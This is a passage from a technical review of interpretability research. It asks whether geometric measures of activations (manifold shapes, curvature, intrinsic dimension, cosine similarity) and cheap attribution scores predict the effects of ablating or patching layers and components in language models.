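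Many of the shapes were causally active, even though only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests. A shape counted as causally active if ablating it changed the correct answer's logit by at least 0.5 more than ablating random directions did. 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited ones met this threshold. Most active shapes failed the four tests because they were inherited. Of the 103 that were both owned and active, 46 passed, and the other 57 failed only because their evidence didn't reach the strictest grade.

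An inherited shape can matter, as in the case of the last digit of a product such as 23 × 17. The answer ends in 1 when the product of the two numbers' last digits is 1, 21 or 81, so the average activation for "ends in 1" is a weighted average of the averages for those three products. Removing the directions for the products of last digits must therefore also remove the directions for the answer's last digit, so all 30 verdicts for this concept were "inherited". But ablating the shape for the answer's last digit still lowered the correct answer's logit by about 0.8 more than random ablation in GPT-J and Pythia, and by 0.4 more in Llama.

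The ownership rule is also strict. It would count a shape as inherited if the evidence for it fell from 10,000 to 2,000, even though the threshold for accepting a shape is only 5. The 81% figure therefore doesn't mean that 81% of the shapes disappeared. It also depends on which related concepts were on the list.

The shapes most likely to carry no computation are in the early layers. At layer 4, ablation changed accuracy by less than two points on average for the main concepts in every model and task, although the two earliest layers tested contained 88 of the 253 owned shapes. But the model may recover from ablation in these layers, because later layers can fetch the digits again from earlier positions in the prompt, so the small change doesn't prove that the shapes are unused.

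Causal use has a narrower meaning here than in manifold steering. Ablating a shape's directions shows that the output depends on something in them, but not that the curve matters, because ablation would also affect a model that used only a straight line in the space those directions span.

### When a model uses only part of a shape

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found such a case. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The activations for numbers lay on a curve, but the model could compare them using a single direction for each. An attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, where the two add up:

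x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number to a distance along its direction. Patching the plane that contains v₁ and v₂ had about as much effect as patching all 3,584 dimensions of the residual stream at that position. A dozen neurons in the next two MLPs then do much of the comparing.

The patches changed which of the two numbers the model chose, but not the numbers themselves. When the researchers inserted activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. So these directions encode the position of the larger number, and the model must get the digits from somewhere else. Hindupur and colleagues claim only that the directions are sufficient to change the answer. They didn't show that the directions are necessary, and the rest of the curve could serve as a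 backup.

If comparison needs only a line, the rest of the curve might do a different job. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, explored this in a tiny model with one attention layer. It reads numbers from 1 to 1,000 and reports the largest so far at each step, with over 99.9% accuracy. Each number i has a learned vector, which they split into two perpendicular parts:

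E_i = a_i p + r_i

The direction p is the one in which the vectors vary most, and a_i increases almost steadily with the number. They call a_i p the order component and the remainder, r_i, the readout component. When the model is at number q, its preference for the maximum m over another number k is

E_q · E_m − E_q · E_k = a_q(a_m − a_k) + r_q · (r_m − r_k)

If the first term is larger, the order component determines which number the model selects. But order alone isn't enough for the model to output that number, because all the order components point in the same direction, so the output step would produce the same number for all of them.

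To test the split, Hindupur and colleagues replaced one component of a number's vector with the same component of a larger number. Suppose the input is 1, 40, 30, 50, 45, 60, and the replacement for 40 comes from 55:

| Replaced part of the vector for 40 | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 40, 40, 50, 50, 60 |
| Order component | 1, 40, 40, 40, 40, 60 |
| Readout component | 1, 55, 55, 50, 50, 60 |
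| Whole vector | 1, 55, 55, 55, 55, 60 |

Replacing the order component of 40 with that of 55 should make 40 rank above 50 but still read as 40. Replacing only its readout component should make it read as 55 until it loses to 50, as it normally would.

| Patch | Positions where the order changed | Positions where the identity changed |
|---|---|---|
| Order component | 40% | Under 1% |
| Readout component | Under 3% | 92% |

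The two parts have different functions, but the order patch often failed, mostly when the competing numbers were close together. In those cases, this model's attention isn't clearly concentrated on one of them.

A linear regression probe predicted the number from its vector with an R² of 0.981, but the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 (an angle of about 77 degrees) with p, the direction that decides the comparison. A researcher who patched along the probe's direction would mostly have missed p.

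The task also doesn't require a curve. Points on a straight line that misses the origin, such as E_i = (a_i, 1), would work as well. If the output vector for number j is (2a_j, −a_j²), its score is

2a_i a_j − a_j² = a_i² − (a_i − a_j)²

which is highest when j = i. A similar curve even appeared in a version of the model whose output step could have read identity from the order component alone. The readout component is therefore necessary in the trained model, but its curvature may not be.

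### Do the shapes come from the data?

Regular shapes can arise even if no computation uses them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces many of these shapes to how often words occur together. For example, how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The paper proves that this regularity produces circles and rippled curves in simple word embeddings, which learn one vector per word from such counts.

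The four seasons make a small example. Let c₀, c₁ and c₂ measure how strongly a season is associated with itself, with a neighbouring season and with the opposite one:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | c₁ |
| Summer | c₁ | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ |
| Autumn | c₂ | c₁ | c₀ | c₁ |
| Winter | c₁ | c₂ | c₁ | c₀ |

Word embeddings learn the main patterns (eigenvectors) of this kind of table. If neighbouring seasons are more closely associated than opposite ones, the strongest patterns are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), apart from a constant that PCA removes. Using these two patterns as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle. With more points, weaker patterns that oscillate faster add ripples to the circle.

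Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in language models. The circle of months remained even when they deleted all co-occurrences between months, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season.

Periodic patterns in numbers are even more widespread. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, in older word embeddings and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. These patterns don't guarantee usable information. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could read a number's last digit only from the transformer's vectors. On the LSTM's vectors, it did no better than chance.

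For example, each number from 0 to 999 can be written as r + 10m, where r is its last digit, and placed on a line at r + Bm. The average positions for the ten last digits are one unit apart whatever B is. With B = 0.01, the numbers form ten separate groups by last digit. With B = 100, the groups are interleaved, and no linear classifier can separate them.

These comparisons don't show whether an untrained transformer would have the shapes, because word embeddings are also trained on text. With random weights, the vectors for "March" and "April" would be unrelated, so there is no obvious reason to expect a circle of months. But periodic patterns in how often numbers occur exist before any training.

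A word embedding has no later layers to use its circle, so the circle's presence can't be evidence that it is used. If a language model learns from the same co-occurrence statistics, it could have the circle whether or not later layers use it. But later layers train on whatever representations are available, so they may come to rely on a shape that arose for other reasons. Karkada and colleagues expect this and cite the line-breaking study as an example. Co-occurrence can't explain every curve. Hindupur and colleagues drew the input numbers for the running-maximum model at random, so no two appeared together especially often, and a curve still formed.

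The shape can also change with the prompt. *Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) told models that the days of the week were in a scrambled order. In Gemma-31B, the distances between the days' activations just before the answer had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the usual one. When told to treat the days as a family tree, the model arranged them by level in the tree. Smaller models often kept the usual circle.

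David and Fomin then replaced one day's activation with another's while Gemma-31B answered which day came next. The model always named the day after the inserted one, using whichever order the prompt had set. A circle measured on ordinary text may therefore be the wrong one to intervene on when the prompt defines its own order. But they swapped whole activations, which they acknowledge doesn't show which directions produce the effect. The model uses the identity of the day and the order in the prompt, but it might do so without using the circle.

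## Are layers with straight or low-dimensional activity less important?

A circle or helix describes how a model arranges the activations for one concept. Researchers also describe whole layers by how sharply the path of activations bends, how many dimensions the activations fill, and how much the layer changes its input. A layer that scores low on these measures might seem unimportant enough to skip.

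### Two paths through the same model

The turning angle is the angle between one step of a path and the next. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), the steps are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their dot product is 1 and their lengths are 1 and √2, so the angle is arccos(1/√2), or 45 degrees.

The points can be the hidden states of successive tokens in one layer, or the states of one word after successive layers. For the path across layers, *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* also divides the total length of the path by the straight-line distance between its ends. This ratio is 1 for a straight path and (1 + √2)/√5, or about 1.08, in the example.

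The same angle between steps means different things across tokens and across layers. If the activations of successive tokens were unrelated, each step would tend to turn back on the previous one, at an angle of about 120 degrees, because it would move away from the point the previous step moved towards. Unrelated updates from successive layers share no such point, so in a space with many dimensions they would meet at about 90 degrees. An angle of 105 degrees is therefore straighter than chance across tokens but more sharply bent than chance across layers, where *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) counts anything above 100 degrees as sharp.

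A layer can also turn each token's own path sharply without changing the steps between tokens, for example by adding the same vector to every token. King and colleagues found the straightest paths across tokens in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-8B, the outer layers tend to push further in directions already present, while the middle layers add more perpendicular updates. Middle layers could therefore seem less active when judged by the path across tokens than by each token's own path.

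### Do straight paths mean idle layers?

King and colleagues tested whether curvature across tokens is related to the model's uncertainty about the next token. They measured curvature as the average of the last three turning angles before each prediction, and uncertainty as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Entropy tended to be lower when the path was straighter. The correlation was strongest around the layers with the straightest paths, near layer 23 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, but even there it was only about 0.15, so curvature accounted for about 2% of the variation in entropy.

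They then pushed the activation at one token in a middle layer by a fifth of the distance to the next token's activation. For each token, they tried 300 pushes of each of five kinds and checked whether pushes that bent the path more also raised the entropy more.

| Directions of the pushes | Did entropy follow curvature? |
|---|---|
| Any direction | No reliable relationship |
| A random plane | No reliable relationship |
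| The two main directions of variation in the layer | No reliable relationship |
| The two main directions of this text's own path | Yes |
| The plane of the last two steps | Yes, most strongly |

The output clearly responds to activations in these straight layers, which counts against the idea that straight layers are idle. It's less clear that the output responds to the bend itself, because a push in the plane of the last two steps also moves the activation towards or away from those of recent tokens, and so may change what it represents. King and colleagues also pushed activations at only one depth in each model, so their results don't show whether straight layers matter more than others.

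In a third experiment, they trained small GPT-2 models from scratch with a penalty on curvature in layers 7 and 8 of 12. Entropy fell slightly on all three test sets. When they rewarded curvature instead, entropy rose on two of the three. They measured these changes only on sentences where training had changed curvature in the intended direction. The ordinary prediction loss stayed about the same, but rose when they applied the penalty in other layers, so the bends in those layers may be useful.

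Straightness also depends on the text. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that paths in the middle layers became straighter with longer context and less straight when the tokens were shuffled. Earlier layers therefore seem to produce straight paths from coherent text, so the straightness of a path at a given layer is weak evidence of what that layer itself adds.

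### Are sharp turns where the computation happens?

Layers with sharp turns might still be especially important, even if straight layers aren't idle. In *Curved Inference*, Manson (2025) measured the path across layers in Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b while changing the tone of a prompt, for example from "practice your delivery repeatedly" to "practice your delivery desperately". Curvature peaked early, around layer 3 of 28 in LLaMA and layers 5–6 of 26 in Gemma. Stronger wording changed curvature significantly more than moderate wording only in LLaMA, and only when the wording was positive.

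Manson's measure isn't the turning angle but the amount of bending per unit of distance:

κ = √(‖a‖²‖v‖² − (a · v)²) / ‖v‖³

Here v is the average step around a layer, and a is the change from one step to the next. Manson weights distances by their effect on the logits. With ordinary distances, the three-point example has a κ of 0.72. Multiplying all the coordinates by ten lowers κ to 0.072 but leaves the angle at 45 degrees.

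This makes some of the results hard to interpret. In LLaMA, curvature (κ) and step size had a correlation of −0.89. Manson suggests this could reflect a trade-off between moving far and changing direction, but the formula automatically gives longer steps a lower κ. Gemma's average κ was about 2,000 times smaller than LLaMA's, and much of that gap could come from the scale of Gemma's activations.

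Manson ran no interventions and wrote that it "remains unclear" whether curvature marks where causally important computation happens. No later study seems to have ablated layers chosen by this measure. Such a test would have to control for depth. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) reports that removing layers from transformers does the most damage near the start, partly because every later layer builds on what the early ones add. Sharp turns in early layers could therefore coincide with large ablation effects even if the turns didn't matter.

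### How many dimensions does a layer use?

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to say where an activation lies among its neighbours. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it takes two directions to contain it. One common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a radius r grows as r^d, so the chance that r₂ is more than twice r₁ is 2^(−d). That is a half on a line, a quarter on a surface and less than one in a thousand in ten dimensions. A simple version of the estimate is

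d = 1 / average of ln(r₂ / r₁)

If a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically about 5% further away than its nearest, the dimension is about 20. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found peak dimensions of 19 to 22 in six models whose residual streams have 768 to 2,048 entries. By this measure, every layer is low-dimensional, and some are only slightly lower than others.

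Studies disagree about which layers have the lowest dimension. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found a peak in dimension in the intermediate layers, near the depth where probes begin to work well. The peak was much smaller for random text and absent in untrained models. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found a dip in the middle layers instead. They collected activations token by token while models solved maths problems, and the measured dimension can easily change with the set of activations used.

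Zhang and colleagues' study also comes closest to an ablation test. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed, relative to their normal size. Skipping middle layers, where dimension was low, caused the largest changes. This is evidence against treating low-dimensional layers as unimportant, but the study didn't report how closely a layer's dimension correlated with the effect of skipping it. A large change in later layers' updates also may not change the model's answer. The researchers measured accuracy when removing attention heads, but they chose the heads by how pairs of them carried information jointly, not by dimension.

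In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) directly tested both measures as ways to choose a layer for probing. They trained probes to detect wrong answers. The table gives the average AUROC on five sets of questions.

| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest curvature across tokens | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 |
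| First clear peak in intrinsic dimension | 0.725 | 0.853 |
| Lowest validation loss of the probe | 0.725 | 0.846 |

Dimension was often highest near the output, where the probes did worse. Choosing the layer where dimension first peaked worked better, though hardly better than training a probe on each layer and comparing their losses. A good layer for reading out a variable may still be a poor one for changing it.

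### Where changes to inputs and outputs work

A layer's importance can depend on which token a researcher changes. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B prompts such as "Two months from January is". To change the input, they added the average activation for another month to the activation at "January" and subtracted the average for January. To change the output, they shifted the activation at the last token in a similar way, using averages for each answer the model gave. They also tried changing only an activation's direction or only its length.

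| Change | At the input month or interval | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and length | Works in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers | Works in roughly the last third |
| Direction only | Largely ineffective | Works in roughly the last third |
| Length only | Ineffective | Ineffective |

The switch was sharp and happened at a similar depth for questions about weekdays and clock times. Although the month's position matters in earlier layers, changing its activity later has no effect, probably because attention heads have already copied what they need from it by two-thirds of the way through the network.

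Output changes fail in early layers because they add the difference between two answers' average activations, which is zero if the last token's activation is still just a sum of a month part and an interval part. Each answer comes from twelve combinations of month and interval, and averaging such sums over the twelve combinations gives the same vector for every answer. The early layers may well respond to other changes at the last token.

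A researcher could have located the transition only roughly from the geometry of activations alone, because the geometry changed gradually while the effects of interventions changed sharply. Using Wikipedia text, Haim and McNamee compared the angles between activations with the differences between the models' predictions. For varied tokens in ordinary text, the two became positively correlated only in the later phase. Distances that also depended on the activations' lengths had no such stable relationship with predictions. This fits the architecture, which normalises activations before the logits, keeping their direction but removing most differences in length.

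It is puzzling that changing only the direction fails at the input. Giving "January" the average direction for "February" should be close to swapping the months, and normalisation discards most of the length before each attention step. Until someone explains this result, it is weak evidence that direction matters only in late layers.

### Can researchers remove layers that change little?

The most common geometric test of a layer compares its input x with its output y:

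score = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The second term is the cosine similarity. People who want smaller models often remove the layers with the lowest scores. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) calls layers "idle" when the similarity exceeds 95%. That threshold still allows fairly large changes. A layer that adds a perpendicular vector a third as long as its input has a similarity of about 95%, and one that adds a perpendicular vector a tenth as long has a similarity of 99.5%.

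*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) compared each layer's cosine-similarity score with the accuracy lost when that layer was removed. Across ten datasets and the 28 middle layers of each model, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo barely changed its input, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66%.

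They also proved that a layer with an arbitrarily low score can be essential. Suppose a layer changes (10, 0) to (10, 0.1), giving a score of 0.00005. If a later layer multiplies the second entry by 1,000, the answer may depend entirely on that change. Other layers can make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

The score still works better than these correlations suggest for producing a smaller general-purpose model. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B using several rules and averaged its accuracy on eight tests.

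| Rule for removing layers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None removed | 70.0% |
| Least loss of accuracy on a mixture of the tests' training data | 65.0% |
| Smallest change to the input (cosine) | 60.1% |
| Gradient-based estimate of the loss | 56.1% |
| Least loss of accuracy on C4, a collection of web text | 50.2% |
| Smallest rise in perplexity | 47.1% |

The cosine rule took about 9 minutes, compared with 4.6 hours for measuring accuracy. It also beat two rules that remove layers and measure the effect. One of these measures accuracy on web text, and the other measures perplexity on the same mixture of training data that the best rule used. The web text result shows how much the choice of behaviour matters, since layers that seem dispensable for predicting ordinary text can be necessary for answering questions. A layer's importance can also differ between specialised tasks. Removing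 layer 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on one set of maths data but only about 1% on a set of coding data.

Reasoning tasks that require the model to write out a solution suffer most. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned what remained on answers from the intact model. With the cosine rule, Llama-3.1-8B kept about 91% of its performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks where it had to write text or code. Even fine-tuning on the training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, didn't restore the models' scores on new ones:

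| Model | Intact | Layers removed | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Small errors that build up over a long answer can't fully explain this. Shrestha and colleagues also removed single layers and asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", scoring only the first token of the answer. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed certain layers near the middle of Llama. News summaries stayed largely stable under the same kind of removal.

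Reasoning doesn't necessarily need every layer, though. Gromov and colleagues removed layers by cosine similarity, and scores dropped immediately on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, the common-sense test. Hinostroza and colleagues used a smaller model and chose which layers to remove by measuring accuracy. HellaSwag scores held up after several removals and GSM8K scores held up after two, so some of the apparent need for every layer came from removing the wrong ones.

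Good performance after fine-tuning isn't evidence that the removed layers did nothing either, because fine-tuning can train the remaining layers to compensate. Hinostroza and colleagues found that even removing a quarter of the layers at random was competitive after fine-tuning.

### Choosing a layer and choosing a component

Curvature and dimension may help researchers decide where to place a probe, and cosine similarity is a reasonable first guide for shrinking a model. But none of the three has been shown to replace intervention for finding causally important layers. A shortcut would also save little time, because testing each layer of a 32-layer model once takes only 32 extra runs per prompt. Repeating the test at different token positions takes longer, but Haim and McNamee's results show why it matters, and a single score per layer can't capture differences between positions.

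These measures are even less useful for choosing a component within a layer. They describe the combined activity of all the layer's heads and neurons, so every component in the layer gets the same score. A layer can also change its input very little because the outputs of its heads largely cancel, and ablating one of those heads could then have a large effect.

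## Which heuristics predict causal effects best when tested on the same components?

Gradient-based scores have mostly predicted causal effects better than other heuristics that need little compute. However, few studies have made the fairest comparison, which is to score the same components with each heuristic and then intervene on them. This comparison leaves out layer-wide measures such as curvature, which can't rank the heads and neurons inside a layer. A heuristic that scores single components well also doesn't always find a good circuit.

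### The main benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four kinds of task: the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. Each method scores every connection or component. Mueller and colleagues then build circuits of different sizes from the highest-scoring ones, starting at 0.1% of the connections, and patch everything outside each circuit. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between that curve and 1 (lower is better).

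The table gives CMD for some of the methods.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Llama-3.1, names | Llama-3.1, arithmetic | Llama-3.1, harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Similarity of output and input vectors | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
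| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Joint integrated gradients, connections | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Real patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |

A random circuit's score of about 0.75 means it does nothing useful until it is nearly the whole model. The benchmark doesn't test any sizes between half of the connections and all of them. If faithfulness is 0 up to the halfway point and 1 at the end, the area between the curve and 1 is 0.5 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, which adds up to 0.75.

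The similarity method selects a connection if the vector one component writes resembles the vector the next one reads, without using gradients or a contrasting prompt. It clearly beat random selection in most of the eleven settings but did worse than random in three. In a model trained to contain a known name-task circuit, it identified the right connections about as well as some gradient methods (AUROC 0.71, against 0.71 to 0.81). Here too, success in an artificial model didn't carry over to ordinary ones.

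Real patching measures each connection's exact effect, but it produced much worse circuits than attribution patching in Qwen-2.5, on both the name task and the colour questions (0.36 against 0.07). Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for real patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that the exact effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together.

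Whole components did worse than connections partly because the benchmark's size measure counts all of a head's outgoing connections when the head is included, even if only one of them matters.

### Later entries and the current leader

In 2025, the organisers invited other researchers to submit methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of several gradient methods and a trained mask, which gave the best CPR on the name task in GPT-2, at 2.43, compared with 1.85 for joint integrated gradients.

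Another team noticed that a connection's score could be positive on some samples of the training data and negative on others. They recalculated the scores on many resamples, discarded connections whose sign was unstable, and reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the connections with the largest positive scores. This method produced some of the best CMD scores, but it did worse than joint integrated gradients on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14. The organisers concluded that no method was a clear winner, because the best one depended on the measure.

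By September 2026, a trained mask led the official ranking by a wide margin. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report an average CPR of 5.6 on the hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns a score s for every component. At each training step, it picks a random budget k and gives each component the weight

α = σ(s + c)

where σ is the sigmoid function and c is chosen so that the weights add up to k. With three components scored 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of 1, the weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. Each component then outputs a mixture of its normal value (with weight α) and its value on the contrasting prompt (with weight 1 − α). Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its answer. Because the budget keeps changing, one set of scores has to work for circuits of every size.

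This method is closely related to the gradient methods. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the scores equal, on average, a version of integrated gradients plus a constant. Further training accounts for the effects of partly removing many components at once. On the benchmark, they report a lower cost than the baseline methods. In an extended set of tests, they trained for 5,000 steps.

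A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. Leaving out components that oppose the right answer can raise the score above that, so a CPR of 5.6 doesn't mean that the circuits describe the model 5.6 times as accurately. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which presents a competing method, finds that most of the mask's lead on the benchmark comes from this overshoot. In its comparison, the mask had the best CPR and the worst CMD.

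Arora and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that large circuits dominate the area under the curve, so even a random order scores about 0.25. Their alternative measure counts how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, and gives small circuits more weight. Their method also does well on that measure, so overshoot alone doesn't explain its success. But a researcher looking for components that suppress an answer shouldn't rely on a mask trained to strengthen it.

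### Direct contributions in reward models

The clearest failure of a cheap ranking involves reward models, which score how good a response is and which developers use to train chatbots. The final score is a weighted sum of the entries of the last vector, so it splits exactly into contributions from each component:

r = b + w · (embedding) + Σ w · (component's output)

Here w is the weight vector of the final step and b is a constant. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) calculated these contributions for the 64 attention and MLP layers of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, then patched each layer with its activation on a worse response. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of the contribution and the size of the patching effect.

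| Type of preference | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For helpfulness in Skywork, the last three MLP layers (29 to 31) made the largest contributions, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first two MLP layers and the first attention layer had the largest effects. Patching the first MLP layer changed the reward by 30.31, while the largest contribution of any layer was 5.60.

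Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, so the figures could easily change with another pair. The finding that late layers contribute most is better supported, because the last MLP layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every setting Nadaf tabulated.

Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, arguing that other components can replace a late layer's contribution but nothing can make up for a damaged early layer. The two measures also cover different tokens, since the contribution includes only what a layer writes at the final token, while the patch replaces the layer's output at every token. The first MLP layer mainly processes individual tokens, so patching it at every token probably comes close to swapping one response for the other. A fairer test would patch only the final token, or use a gradient that includes effects through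 later layers and earlier positions.

The results are therefore evidence against using direct contributions to find all the important layers, but they provide little evidence about attribution patching. Using direct contributions also saved only a modest amount of computation in absolute terms. Contributions took about 10 seconds per pair, and patching all 64 layers took about 30 minutes.

### One gradient score, three interventions

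A gradient score may predict one intervention well and another badly. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) tested attribution patching on sparse autoencoder features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Intervention | Rank correlation with the gradient score |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.838 |
| Zero ablation | 0.36 |
| Mean ablation | 0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

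The first figure comes from 1,000 random features, and the correlation was above 0.95 among the 5% with the highest scores. The other two must come from far fewer features, because a correlation of 0.36 has the reported p-value of 0.01 with about 50 features and would have a far smaller one with 1,000. The ablation figures are therefore much less certain.

The weak match with zero ablation is surprising because the score multiplies a feature's activation by its gradient, which is the usual formula for estimating the effect of zero ablation. Until someone repeats the test with more features, the safest course is for researchers to check a gradient score against the intervention they plan to use.

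The ranking also depends on the text used to compute it. In Pythia-70M, Sarkar and Deka looked for the 56 features of a published circuit for subject-verb agreement. On suitable sentences, the top 1% of features by gradient score included 24 of them, and the top 5% included 55. On general text, recall fell to 4%. The high recall on suitable sentences is partly circular, because the researchers who published the circuit had also used gradients to find it.

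Sarkar and Deka also found that the correlation between a feature's gradient score and how often it is active on general text differed in direction between types of autoencoder. In three of the four types, rarely active features tended to have higher gradient scores, with rank correlations from −0.10 to −0.70. In the fourth, which keeps only the k strongest features for each token, the correlation was +0.74.

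### A head property that works only across layers

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) tested whether a head's behaviour on English text predicts its importance in tasks without language. The study measured how strongly each of the 192 heads in six middle layers of Gemma 4 31B attends to earlier copies of the current word. It then trained small input and output layers around the frozen heads for four such tasks, including copying strings of bits, and zeroed each head in turn.

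Five heads ranked first or second in damage on at least one task, and four of them were among the 38 heads with the highest copying scores. If the two rankings were unrelated, the probability of at least four being in that group would be 0.006. A stricter test, which allowed for other scores and cut-offs the study might have chosen, gave a probability of 0.013 for this overlap.

Within a single layer, the relationship was reversed. Bektursun trained a simulated robot controller around layer 26 and zeroed each of that layer's 32 heads. Zeroing heads with higher copying scores tended to do less damage (rank correlation of −0.37). Copying score, activation size, activation variation and output weight size together explained only 15% of the differences in damage, and none of the four was a significant predictor.

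Zeroing the head with the best copying score among those named in that layer still cut the robot's success rate from 63% to 10%, while zeroing a head with a low copying score cut it to 47%. Over five training runs, the first drop was on average 1.8 times as large as the second. In the original run, however, it was only 1.2 times as large as the drop from zeroing a control head with similar output weights.

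The reversal resembles the one for mutual information in small image classifiers, where comparisons within a layer and across layers also disagreed. But here the task also changed, from strings of symbols to robot control, and the result across layers depended on only five heads, so we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from looking within one layer.

### Has anyone compared geometry with attribution?

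No published study seems to have ranked the same heads, neurons or features both by manifold shape, trajectory curvature or intrinsic dimension and by attribution patching, then checked both rankings with interventions. Neither the claim that regular regions hold the important computations nor the claim that they are empty has been tested this way. For whole layers, the pruning study by Hinostroza and colleagues found that the cosine rule did slightly better than a gradient-based rule.

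The closest test for smaller components uses another kind of geometry. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, process two possible answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", on their own and subtract one final vector from the other. They then score a component by how far its output moves in that direction between the clean and corrupted prompts:

score = (change in the component's contribution to the residual stream) · Δr / ‖Δr‖

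where Δr is the difference between the two answers' vectors. This captures only the direct effect, so they also pass importance back from each component to the earlier ones that supply its input.

Saurez and colleagues report circuits about as good as those from gradient methods on the name task, subject-verb agreement and multiple-choice questions, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. This is encouraging because the method doesn't use backpropagation. However, it uses only the last token and ignores normalisation. It also measures alignment with one useful direction, and a component can have that alignment whether its activations lie on a smooth curve or have no clear shape.

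Sarkar and Deka's results suggest the opposite for sparse features. On average, features with high gradient scores were about as similar in direction to the other features as matched controls were. But they didn't test the two groups with real interventions, so this result only relates geometry to attribution. Average similarity is also only one simple property of how features are arranged.

### Different scores select different circuits

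Two gradient-based methods can also disagree strongly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied joint integrated gradients and relevance patching to six tasks in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For the same prompt, the two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. If both methods had a correlation above about 0.82 with the true effects, their correlation with each other would have to be higher than 0.36, so on a typical prompt at least one of them must be a fairly poor guide to the effects of single components. Joint integrated gradients may be the weaker one, because its scores include interactions between components.

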